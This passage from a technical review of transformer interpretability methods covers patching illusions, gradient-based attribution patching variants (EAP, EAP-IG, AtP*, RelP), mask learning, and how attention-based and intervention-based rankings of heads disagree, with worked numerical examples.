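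A search for the direction with the largest effect could find this diagonal and lead researchers to conclude that it stores the feature. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP block of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Most of its effect disappeared when they removed the part that later components could not read. They also found the illusion in factual recall.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even an intuitively correct explanation could meet it, and that the examples found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Both groups accept the arithmetic but disagree about when a direction with an inactive part should count as a wrong explanation, given that real networks may spread a feature over directions that no one would call separate pathways.

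Patching whole components avoids this problem, as the example shows. The directions in ACC++ are also less prone to it. They come from the query-key weights of the head that reads them, so they contain no part that the head ignores, and the method doesn't choose them for their effect on the answer.

### Detecting a conflict and resolving it

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) raise a different objection in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, arguing that patching produces false positives when one component detects a conflict and another resolves it.

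In one task used by Jiao and colleagues, the prompt contains examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model has to work out that the question mark means addition. The researchers changed one example so that it followed a different operation. Across their tasks and models, this lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the operation in the altered example 81% of the time.

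Jiao and colleagues identified two groups of heads behind the errors. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to a particular example and change their output considerably when that example changes. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, give less support to the right operation when the examples conflict. Patching in activations from a prompt without a conflict can misidentify the susceptible heads, because restoring an early head can remove the conflict before it reaches the late ones. The answer then improves and the early head gets a high score, although it did not resolve the conflict. They therefore located the susceptible heads by measuring each head's direct contribution to the logits.

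Jiao and colleagues make this argument in a single paragraph and didn't run a patching experiment to see how many false positives it would produce. The early heads would be false positives in a search for the heads that resolve the conflict, but correct results in a search for the heads that cause the error. The paper's ablations support this, since removing vulnerability heads improved performance on the altered prompts by up to 11% relative to the unablated model.

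Path patching should avoid much of the problem because it measures a head's direct path to the logits while holding all the other heads fixed, so restoring an early head doesn't change the late heads' outputs. But a head's direct contribution is also ambiguous, since a late head might only be passing on a preference that formed earlier. In a case study of Qwen3-4B, ablating the early vulnerability heads made the leading susceptible heads, which come later, less responsive to the altered example, so at least part of the late heads' output depended on the early ones.

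## Gradient and mask-based substitutes for patching

Patching the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small one at a time requires a separate model run for each edge. Most of the faster alternatives run the model a few times and estimate each patch's effect.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda's attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation measures how fast the output changes as each number in that activation changes. Multiplying each of these rates by the amount the patch changes that number, then adding the products, gives the estimate. It would be exact if the output were linear in the activation.

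Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and $M$ the measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The first-order Taylor expansion around $a$ is

$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M,$$

so the estimated effect of the patch is $(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M$. Suppose a head writes (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the counterfactual one, and the gradient is (0.4, 3). The estimate is −2 × 0.4 + 0 × 3 = −0.8. The second entry has more influence on the output, but it contributes nothing because the patch doesn't change it.

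One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives all the gradients.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge from component $u$ to component $v$ adds $u$'s output, $z_u$, to the input of $v$. Patching the edge changes that input by $z'_u - z_u$, so the score is

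$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M,$$

where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Since this input is a plain sum, the gradient is the same for every edge that leads into it. One backward pass is still enough, and what remains is one dot product per edge. EAP averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

The signs of the scores are also informative. On IOI, edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, because patching them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the negative name movers had mostly positive scores. Scores for edges from earlier heads, including the S-inhibition heads, were centred on zero.

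A linear estimate cannot represent interactions. The estimated effect of patching two edges together is always the sum of their separate estimates.

EAP also fails with some measures of the output, such as the KL divergence from the unmodified model. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the original run, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures such as the logit difference, although Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence for ACDC.

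### Saturated attention weights

Even with a suitable measure, the gradient can be close to zero where a large change would matter. Attention weights often cause this. If a head splits its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by $g$, the weight on the first is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and its slope with respect to $g$ is $p(1-p)$. This slope is largest when the two weights are equal and close to zero when one token has nearly all the attention.

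Suppose the gap is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the counterfactual one. The weight on the first token falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change of 8 predicts a drop of 0.02. Attribution patching would therefore estimate very little change in a head that has switched its attention almost completely.

The remedy is to take the gradient at several points between the two runs and average the results.

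| Where one takes the gradient | Score gaps used | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original run only | 6 | 0.02 |
| Both runs | 6, −2 | 0.43 |
| Five steps, including the original run | 6, 4.4, 2.8, 1.2, −0.4 | 0.78 |
| Five midpoints | 5.2, 3.6, 2, 0.4, −1.2 | 0.89 |
| True drop | | 0.88 |

Most of the drop happens while the gap is between about 2 and −2, and the gradient at 6 gives almost no information about that region. The error also depends on the direction of the patch. A single gradient taken at the counterfactual run, where the slope is 0.105, predicts a change of 0.84, which is nearly right.

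### Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

Integrated gradients averages gradients at points along a straight path between two inputs, and ACC++ uses it to rank signals within one head. As the number of points grows, the average gradient multiplied by the total change in input approaches the exact difference in the function's value between the two ends. Researchers first used the method to find which parts of an input matter. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP to get EAP-IG.

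Their version takes the path through the model's input. If $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, the score of an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

The method runs the model on $m$ blends of the two prompts and uses the resulting gradients for every edge. With $m = 1$ this is ordinary EAP. The method can also use KL divergence, because a blended prompt gives a different output from the original, so the gradient there is no longer zero.

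Hanna and colleagues used five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. Three steps would have worked about as well in their tests, although the original work on integrated gradients recommended between 20 and 300. They suggest that fewer steps may be enough because two similar prompts are closer together than a photograph and the blank image often used as its baseline. They also suspect that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding a good circuit.

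Another reason to doubt that more steps would help is that blending the inputs changes every activation in the model at once, whereas a patch changes only one edge. The exactness of integrated gradients applies to the path as a whole, so even with infinitely many steps, an edge's score need not equal the effect of patching it.

A second variant, which Samuel Marks and others proposed for circuits made of learned features, is closer to patching. It blends a component's own activation between its two values and leaves the prompt unchanged. Components in the same layer can share these runs, but changing an early layer alters the later ones, so each layer needs its own set and the number of runs grows with depth. In the comparison by Hanna and colleagues, this activation variant did about as well as the input variant despite needing more runs. A shortcut that blended all components' activations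 at once did worse than the input variant on five of six tasks.

The simplest alternative, which averages the gradients from the original and counterfactual runs with no blends in between, did surprisingly well. EAP-IG clearly beat it on only one task, subject-verb agreement. In the attention example, this average recovers only half of the true drop, but that may be enough to keep an important edge near the top of a ranking.

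For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a poor gradient also led EAP to give too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential for the task. Many of the heads EAP selected were useless because they had no incoming edges in the circuit. When Hanna and colleagues removed such heads, nothing remained of EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, however, with logit difference as the measure, circuits built from real patching scores soon kept more than 80% of the model's behaviour, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

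### AtP*

AtP*, which János Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, handles saturated attention by recalculating the softmax with the patched queries or keys and using the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example above, it would calculate the drop of 0.88 exactly. This takes more computation than a plain gradient but much less than running the whole model again.

AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later components, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear estimate puts the decrease at 1.00, the component appears to do nothing. AtP* repeats the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. Effects that cancel in the full calculation are unlikely to cancel in every repeat, so the component is harder to overlook.

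### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, the procedure that Chefer, Gur and Wolf used to correct rollout. This changes how the backward pass treats the model's non-linear parts. Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

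In the models tested, the coefficient differs from the gradient mainly because the backward pass treats certain factors as constants, such as the scale in layer normalisation. Suppose the final stream is (4, 3) on the original prompt and (−4, 3) on the counterfactual one, normalisation scales the vector to length one, and the logit difference is the first entry of the result. The logit difference then goes from 0.8 to −0.8, a change of −1.6. The gradient at the original prompt predicts a change of only −0.58. Holding the scale fixed at its original value gives −8/5, or −1.6, which is exact because both vectors have the same length.

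RelP also changes the activation functions in the MLP blocks. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $x$ goes from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00. GELU slopes slightly downwards at −1, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed at its original value of 0.16 and predicts a rise of 0.32, which has the right sign but is still much too small.

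These rules can be less accurate than the ordinary gradient, because holding the scale fixed ignores the self-repair that normalisation causes. In the earlier example, removing (2, 0) from the stream (4, 3) leaves a logit difference of 0.55. RelP's rule predicts 0.40, while the ordinary gradient predicts 0.66, which is slightly closer.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with the activation patching effects for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell.

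| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. The difference was largest for MLP outputs. Nanda had found that the first MLP block in GPT-2 small behaves like an extension of the token embeddings, and that linear estimates of its effect are unreliable.

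Attention improved less in most models, as expected, because RelP used no special rule for it. RelP still backpropagated through the softmax as usual, so it would make the same error as attribution patching in the example with gaps of 6 and −2. A rule for attention exists, but it treats the attention weights as constants, so a method that used it would ignore any effect a component has on where later heads attend. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers by changing where they attend.

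RelP's estimates also correlated only moderately with real patching in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. All these correlations come from one task, so they do not establish how well RelP works in general. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits of learned features in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took much less computation.

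### Learning which edges to keep

The methods so far score each edge separately and then select the best ones. Mask learning searches for the whole set at once. Each edge gets a number $m_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, and the input to component $v$ becomes

$$\sum_u \big(m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u\big).$$

At 1 the edge carries its current value, and at 0 it carries its value from the counterfactual prompt. Hanna and colleagues use the same formula, with every number fixed at 0 or 1, to run a finished circuit. Mask learning instead adjusts the numbers by gradient descent while leaving the model's own weights alone. The aim is to minimise

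$$D(m) + \lambda\sum m_{uv},$$

where $D$ is how far the output departs from the full model's and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping an edge.

EAP can miss edges that substitute for each other. Suppose the output is wrong only when edges A and B are both missing, so that $D = (1-m_A)(1-m_B)$. In the full model both masks are 1, so the gradient of $D$ with respect to each mask is zero, and EAP would give both edges a score of zero. A search that discards low-scoring edges would then remove both and break the behaviour.

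With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 1 if both edges are removed, 0.2 if both are kept, and 0.1 if one is kept. The penalty first pushes both masks below 1. Once B is partly removed, A's gradient is no longer zero, and vice versa. If A's mask is slightly larger, it rises back to 1 and B's falls to 0. The result preserves the behaviour, but which edge survives can depend on chance, and the final mask does not show that B would have worked equally well.

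Edge pruning and uniform gradient sampling are two versions of this idea. A mask of 0.5 feeds a component a mixture of two runs, but a circuit must either include an edge or leave it out. Edge pruning therefore draws masks from a distribution that favours values of exactly 0 and 1, then rounds any remaining intermediate values at the end. Uniform gradient sampling learns the probability of including each edge. On each batch of prompts, it sets some masks to 0, some to 1, and others to random values in between, and it uses the gradients at those intermediate values to adjust the probabilities. This resembles integrated gradients, except that the other edges also vary at random, so an edge's score reflects how much it matters in many partly damaged versions of the model.

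Mask learning requires a training run for each task and a choice of settings such as $\lambda$. Because it optimises directly for matching the full model's output, it is likely to find a small set of edges that does so, but the full model may rely on a different set.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant part, $\beta$, and an irrelevant part, $\gamma$, and follows both through the model. It uses no gradients or training. To test a head, Hsu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the head's average output and $\beta$ to its output minus that average. Each later operation has a rule for dividing its result between the two parts.

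1. A linear layer multiplies $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by its matrix separately and divides any added constant in proportion to the size of the two results.
2. An attention score counts as relevant only where a relevant key meets a relevant query. All other products go to the irrelevant part.
3. The relevant attention weights are the softmax of the relevant scores, and they multiply only the relevant values. Whatever is left of the head's output is irrelevant.

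The score for the head's effect on a later component is the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$ at that component. The search starts from the output, selects the heads that influence it most, and then looks for earlier heads that influence those. It also prunes heads whose removal improves task performance.

Hsu and colleagues describe the equations as free of approximation. The two parts always add up to the real activation, but the way it is divided between them is a convention, especially in attention. Suppose a key is 1 + 2 and a query is 1 + 3, with the relevant part first in each. The score is 3 × 4 = 12, of which the rule labels 1 × 1 = 1 as relevant. But removing the relevant parts lowers the score to 2 × 3 = 6, a drop of 6. The decomposition therefore doesn't measure the effect of an ablation, even though every step is exact.

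It nevertheless worked well on the three tasks tested: IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. On average, a head in the hand-made circuit scored higher than one outside it about 97% of the time, and the search took seconds where ACDC often took hours. The method was particularly good at finding the negative and backup name movers. The score does not depend on whether a contribution helps or harms the right answer, so opposing heads are no harder to find than supporting ones, but the score does not distinguish between them. Hsu and colleagues searched only for attention heads, not MLP blocks, and had to tune details such as how many heads to select at each step.

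### How closely the estimates follow real patching

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with patching edge by edge on docstring completion, using a model small enough to patch every edge. The match was weak ($R^2$ of 0.27, or a correlation of about 0.52), and EAP tended to overstate effects by roughly a factor of two. When they gradually moved the activations on the worst edges from one value to the other, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the full change. The saturated attention weight has the opposite problem, because its initial slope is too flat.

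These edges all came from the embeddings. Syed and colleagues think a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, which would explain the curve. If so, the blended prompts in EAP-IG may cause a similar problem.

In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the real effects of patching on all six of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, higher than EAP's on every task. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's complete ranking of edges was closer to the ranking from real patching.

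A similar disagreement appears in a much larger model. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that help Llama-3.1-70B complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They scrambled the patterns, restored each head's average output from the intact prompts, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer. They then estimated the same effects with attribution patching. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.60.

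The two correlations differ because most components have almost no effect. A Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few large effects. A rank correlation gives the order of two irrelevant heads as much weight as the order of two important ones, and the order of the irrelevant heads is mostly noise. If five of 100 heads have effects of about 1 and the rest have effects of about 0.001, an estimate that gets the five right and orders the other 95 randomly would have a Pearson correlation of almost 1 and a Spearman correlation of about 0.14.

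For finding a circuit, the highest-ranked heads or edges matter most. In the 70B model, attribution patching and activation patching agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150, out of 5,120. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, EAP-IG agreed with activation patching better than EAP did only among roughly the top 50 edges, but that may be enough to explain why its circuits were more faithful.

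The 70B result is encouraging, but Pinier and colleagues caution that it comes from one model and that the complete rankings are not interchangeable. The result also covers whole heads rather than edges. The correlation for attention outputs was much lower in Qwen2-7B, which suggests that accuracy depends on more than model size, although the two studies used different tasks and kinds of patch.

The estimates are most reliable for the highest-scoring edges, so researchers can use them to choose which edges to test with real patching. On docstring completion, Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then ran ACDC on the rest. This recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone and left ACDC far fewer edges to test.

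## Heads that attend strongly and heads that change the output

Reading attention weights takes a single run of the model, so it would be convenient if the heads with the most striking attention were also the ones that change the output. A few studies have compared these two sets of heads within the same model. Earlier, researchers debated whether the words that receive the most attention are the ones that change the output.

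### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and store a state at each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

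Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.37. For one negative review, a very different set of weights gave the same prediction, and shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

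Part of the problem was probably that each state already mixed information from several words. The same kind of mixing makes late-layer attention hard to interpret in a transformer. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights for each text and ignored the part of the network that computes them. A review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention could not differ from the original as much as Jain and Wallace's weights had without affecting the predictions.

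They then fixed each set of weights in a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights should not be treated as the one faithful explanation of a prediction, but argued that they could still provide a plausible one. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained text classifiers and similarly concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and recommend using attention to suggest hypotheses and interventions to test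 them.

### Equal selectivity, unequal effects

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so no head attends more than another in total. "Attends strongly" must therefore refer to some feature of the head's attention, such as how concentrated it is.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, measured concentration in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. It receives labelled rows and a new row, and predicts the new row's label in one run. The researchers studied the heads that move information between columns, of which there are three in each of 18 layers. These heads attend to blocks of columns, and their normalised entropy is

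$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log F}\sum_{k=1}^{F} a_k \log a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the attention weight on block $k$ and $F$ is the number of blocks. It is 0 when one block gets all the attention and 1 when all blocks get the same amount. With four blocks, a head that gives 94% to one and 2% to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.21.

In the first task, the label was $a \cdot b + c$ for three random inputs. For each head number, the table shows the lowest entropy and the largest effects, with the layer in brackets. Effects are in standard deviations.

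| | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.61 (layer 0) | 0.21 (layer 6) |
| Largest ablation effect | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.076 (layer 0) |
| Largest patching effect | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.228 (layer 6) |

The clearest comparison is between heads 0 and 2 in layer 0. Both had an entropy of 0.22, so someone choosing heads by selectivity would have rated them equally. But ablating head 2 had the largest effect of any head in the model, while ablating head 0 did almost nothing.

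The two interventions also gave different results. Ablation made head 2 look about five times as important as the others, while patching gave all three heads similar peak effects. Ablating head 2 had the largest effect in layer 0, and patching it had the largest effect in layer 6. Gupta and colleagues say the head is most necessary in one layer and best able to restore the output in the other. But layers in a transformer normally have separate weights, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are different components that share a number, and the two methods therefore ranked different components highest.

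This is not surprising given what each method replaces. The patching experiment shifted some of the input values and then restored one head's original output. Restoring a head in layer 0 leaves the shifted values in the residual stream, where later heads can still read them. Ablation removes everything the head contributes, including information that the shift did not affect.

Gupta and colleagues treat the low entropy of head 2 in layer 6 as further evidence that the head is important. This evidence is weak because head 2 in layer 0 had almost the same entropy. Low entropy would have been consistent with the result of either intervention.

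The second task used 50 inputs, and the label was the square of their sum. Head 0 was again selective in layer 0, with almost no ablation effect. Head 1 was not selective, with a lowest reported entropy of 0.63, but ablating it in layer 17 had an effect of 0.035, nearly half of head 2's maximum of 0.074. Gupta and colleagues call selectivity necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. The result for head 1 suggests that selectivity may not be necessary, which makes sense for a task that requires adding up 50 inputs.

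Some patches in this task made the output worse. Restoring head 1 in layer 17 moved the output in the wrong direction by 25.5% of the gap, and restoring head 2 in layer 13 did so by 18.5%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by these layers the restored activations no longer fit the rest of the altered run. A ranking by absolute effect would put both heads near the top without showing the direction of their effects.

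The study covers one model and two artificial tasks, and it doesn't establish why head 0 had so little effect in layer 0.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in this, even in large models. It identifies these heads by their copying behaviour on repeated sequences.

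Researchers later found another group of heads by intervention. The outputs of these heads can be combined into a function vector, which represents the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two groups in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head in both ways.

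1. For the induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. The score is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.
2. For the function-vector score, they gave the model ten examples with the answers shuffled. They replaced the head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose.

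Yin and Steinhardt then took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 15% overlap is about three heads.

But the scores were related. In most models, the function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were around the same percentiles for function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place. A list of the top 20 heads by attention would have missed most of the function-vector heads, but a list of the top 100 could have included many of them.

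The correlation also affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they repeated this but left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy considerably. The difference between the effects of the two groups grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

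The heads picked by the induction score still matter by another measure. The 2022 work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two groups seem to contribute to different abilities that researchers had both called in-context learning.

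The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on tasks with examples and tested them on other tasks of the same kind, but chose the induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents simple overfitting, but the experiment can't fully separate the advantage of choosing heads by intervention from the advantage of choosing them on prompts similar to the test prompts.

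A head can also change type during training. In seven models from Pythia, a family with public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

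Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism later. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The heads that change during training may also perform both functions, with their induction scores falling because their attention has become more varied. But function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a lot for accuracy, which is hard to explain if the function-vector mechanism depends on induction. Removing induction heads during training would be a more direct test, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

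### Ablating heads chosen by attention

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used attention to choose candidate heads and then ablated them. They studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they compared the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word with people's ratings of how related its two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

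Rivière and Trott looked for heads that attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning. They also checked whether this attention grew during training as the model improved. In the 14-million-parameter model, they chose heads 3.1 and 3.2, which are in the same layer. On average, head 3.2 gave 76% of its attention to the word that settled the meaning.

They then changed the sentences to "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", but head 3.2 mostly attended to "of". Head 3.2 evidently attends largely to the previous word, whatever it is. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads still attended to the deciding word when it was further away, and some did so even when it was a verb or noun rather than an adjective.

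The researchers ablated a head by setting its query and key matrices to zero. The head still copied information through its value vectors, but token content no longer determined where it attended. This tests the attention pattern more directly than removing the whole head. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

Averaged over checkpoints throughout training, ablating the chosen heads in the small model reduced performance by about 21 percentage points more than ablating the controls. Performance was measured as a share of the intact model's. Head 3.2 also mattered, especially later in training. The deciding word always came immediately before the ambiguous one in the original sentences, so attending to the previous word was enough. Selecting heads by attention had therefore found a useful head but made its role look more specific than it was.

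In the larger model, Rivière and Trott ablated the six heads whose attention had held up best across the tests, but the effect was about 30 times smaller than in the small model. In the layer that best matched the human ratings, the effect was no larger than for the controls. They suggest that other heads perform the same function, since the larger model has 16 times as many. So the heads with the more convincing attention patterns had the weaker effects, the reverse of what a researcher looking only at attention would probably have expected.

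### Making attention sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to interpret. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention link a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and key, and a closed gate sets the link's attention weight to exactly zero. They then continued training two existing models to use as few links as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original level.

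GPT-2 small ended up using 0.22% of its attention links, with an original loss of 3.48 and a target of 3.50. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with an original loss of 2.25 and a target of 2.29. Both models' final losses were within 0.01 of their targets.

Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by patching them one at a time. They then kept just enough of the highest-ranked heads to account for 90% of the logit difference and froze the rest at zero or their average output. On a prompt that required GPT-2 to copy a sequence of letters, this took 61 of the original model's 144 heads but nine in the sparse version. On IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

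The sparse model was also easier to trace through learned features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the researchers looked for the heads that carried information from features for "large" to the answer "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of the connection in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. Across ten examples, 90% of the effect passed through 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original.

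A sparse attention map should be a better guide. In an ordinary transformer, even a weight of 0.01 can matter if the value vector is long, and hundreds of small weights can add up. A closed gate passes nothing, so a missing link rules out direct communication between those positions through that head. A head can also close all its gates when it has nothing useful to attend to, which removes much of the need for an attention sink.

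But an open link may still carry information that doesn't affect the answer. Draye and colleagues chose their heads by patching, so they did not test whether selecting heads by attention alone would give the same ones. They also scored each head separately, and 61 heads may be far more than the smallest sufficient set in the original model. Some of the improvement could come from simple rankings working better after the extra training.

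More seriously, the circuit belongs to a different model. The two models have similar loss, so they predict text about equally well, but they may use different mechanisms. The extra training could have removed unnecessary links from an existing circuit, or moved the computation to other heads and the MLP blocks. Testing the nine heads in the original GPT-2 would help distinguish these possibilities.

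### Why the rankings disagree

When a head attends strongly but has little effect, the simplest explanation is that it attends to a position with little content, such as an attention sink. Norm-weighted attention can detect this in the original run. For example, if head 0 in TabPFN's first layer writes very short vectors, its selective attention would have little effect on the output.

If the vector is long, a later component may cancel its effect, or a backup may replace it after the ablation. In either case, the head has a large direct effect and a small total effect. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and head B responds to A in one of these ways.

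| | Both heads present | A ablated | A and B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cancels most of A | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B replaces most of A | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1.8 | 0 |

Ablating head A alone lowers the logit difference by 0.2 whether head B was cancelling A or acting as its backup. Ablating both heads lowers it by 0.2 if B was cancelling A, but by 2 if B was a backup.

Redundancy can also hide a head's importance without any such response if two heads always supply the same information. This could explain the weak effects in Pythia-410M. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance then depends on which other heads are present.

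MLP blocks are non-linear, so they can produce disagreements in both directions. Suppose a neuron outputs only the part of its input above zero. If the input is −5, a head that adds 3 has no effect, because the result is still negative. If the input is −0.1, a head that adds only 0.3 turns the neuron on, and later weights can amplify the result. The first head may attend strongly and write a long vector, while the second scores low on both measures. Telling them apart requires recomputing the MLP block with and without each head's contribution.

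## How a recovered circuit is scored

When two methods rank different heads highest, researchers usually decide between them by turning each ranking into a circuit, ablating everything outside it, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. That amount is the circuit's faithfulness. Researchers also compare circuits with a known or hand-made answer, and they test token maps by deleting words.

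### Faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual one. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated. If the ablation inserts counterfactual activations, the empty circuit behaves exactly as the full model does on the counterfactual prompt.

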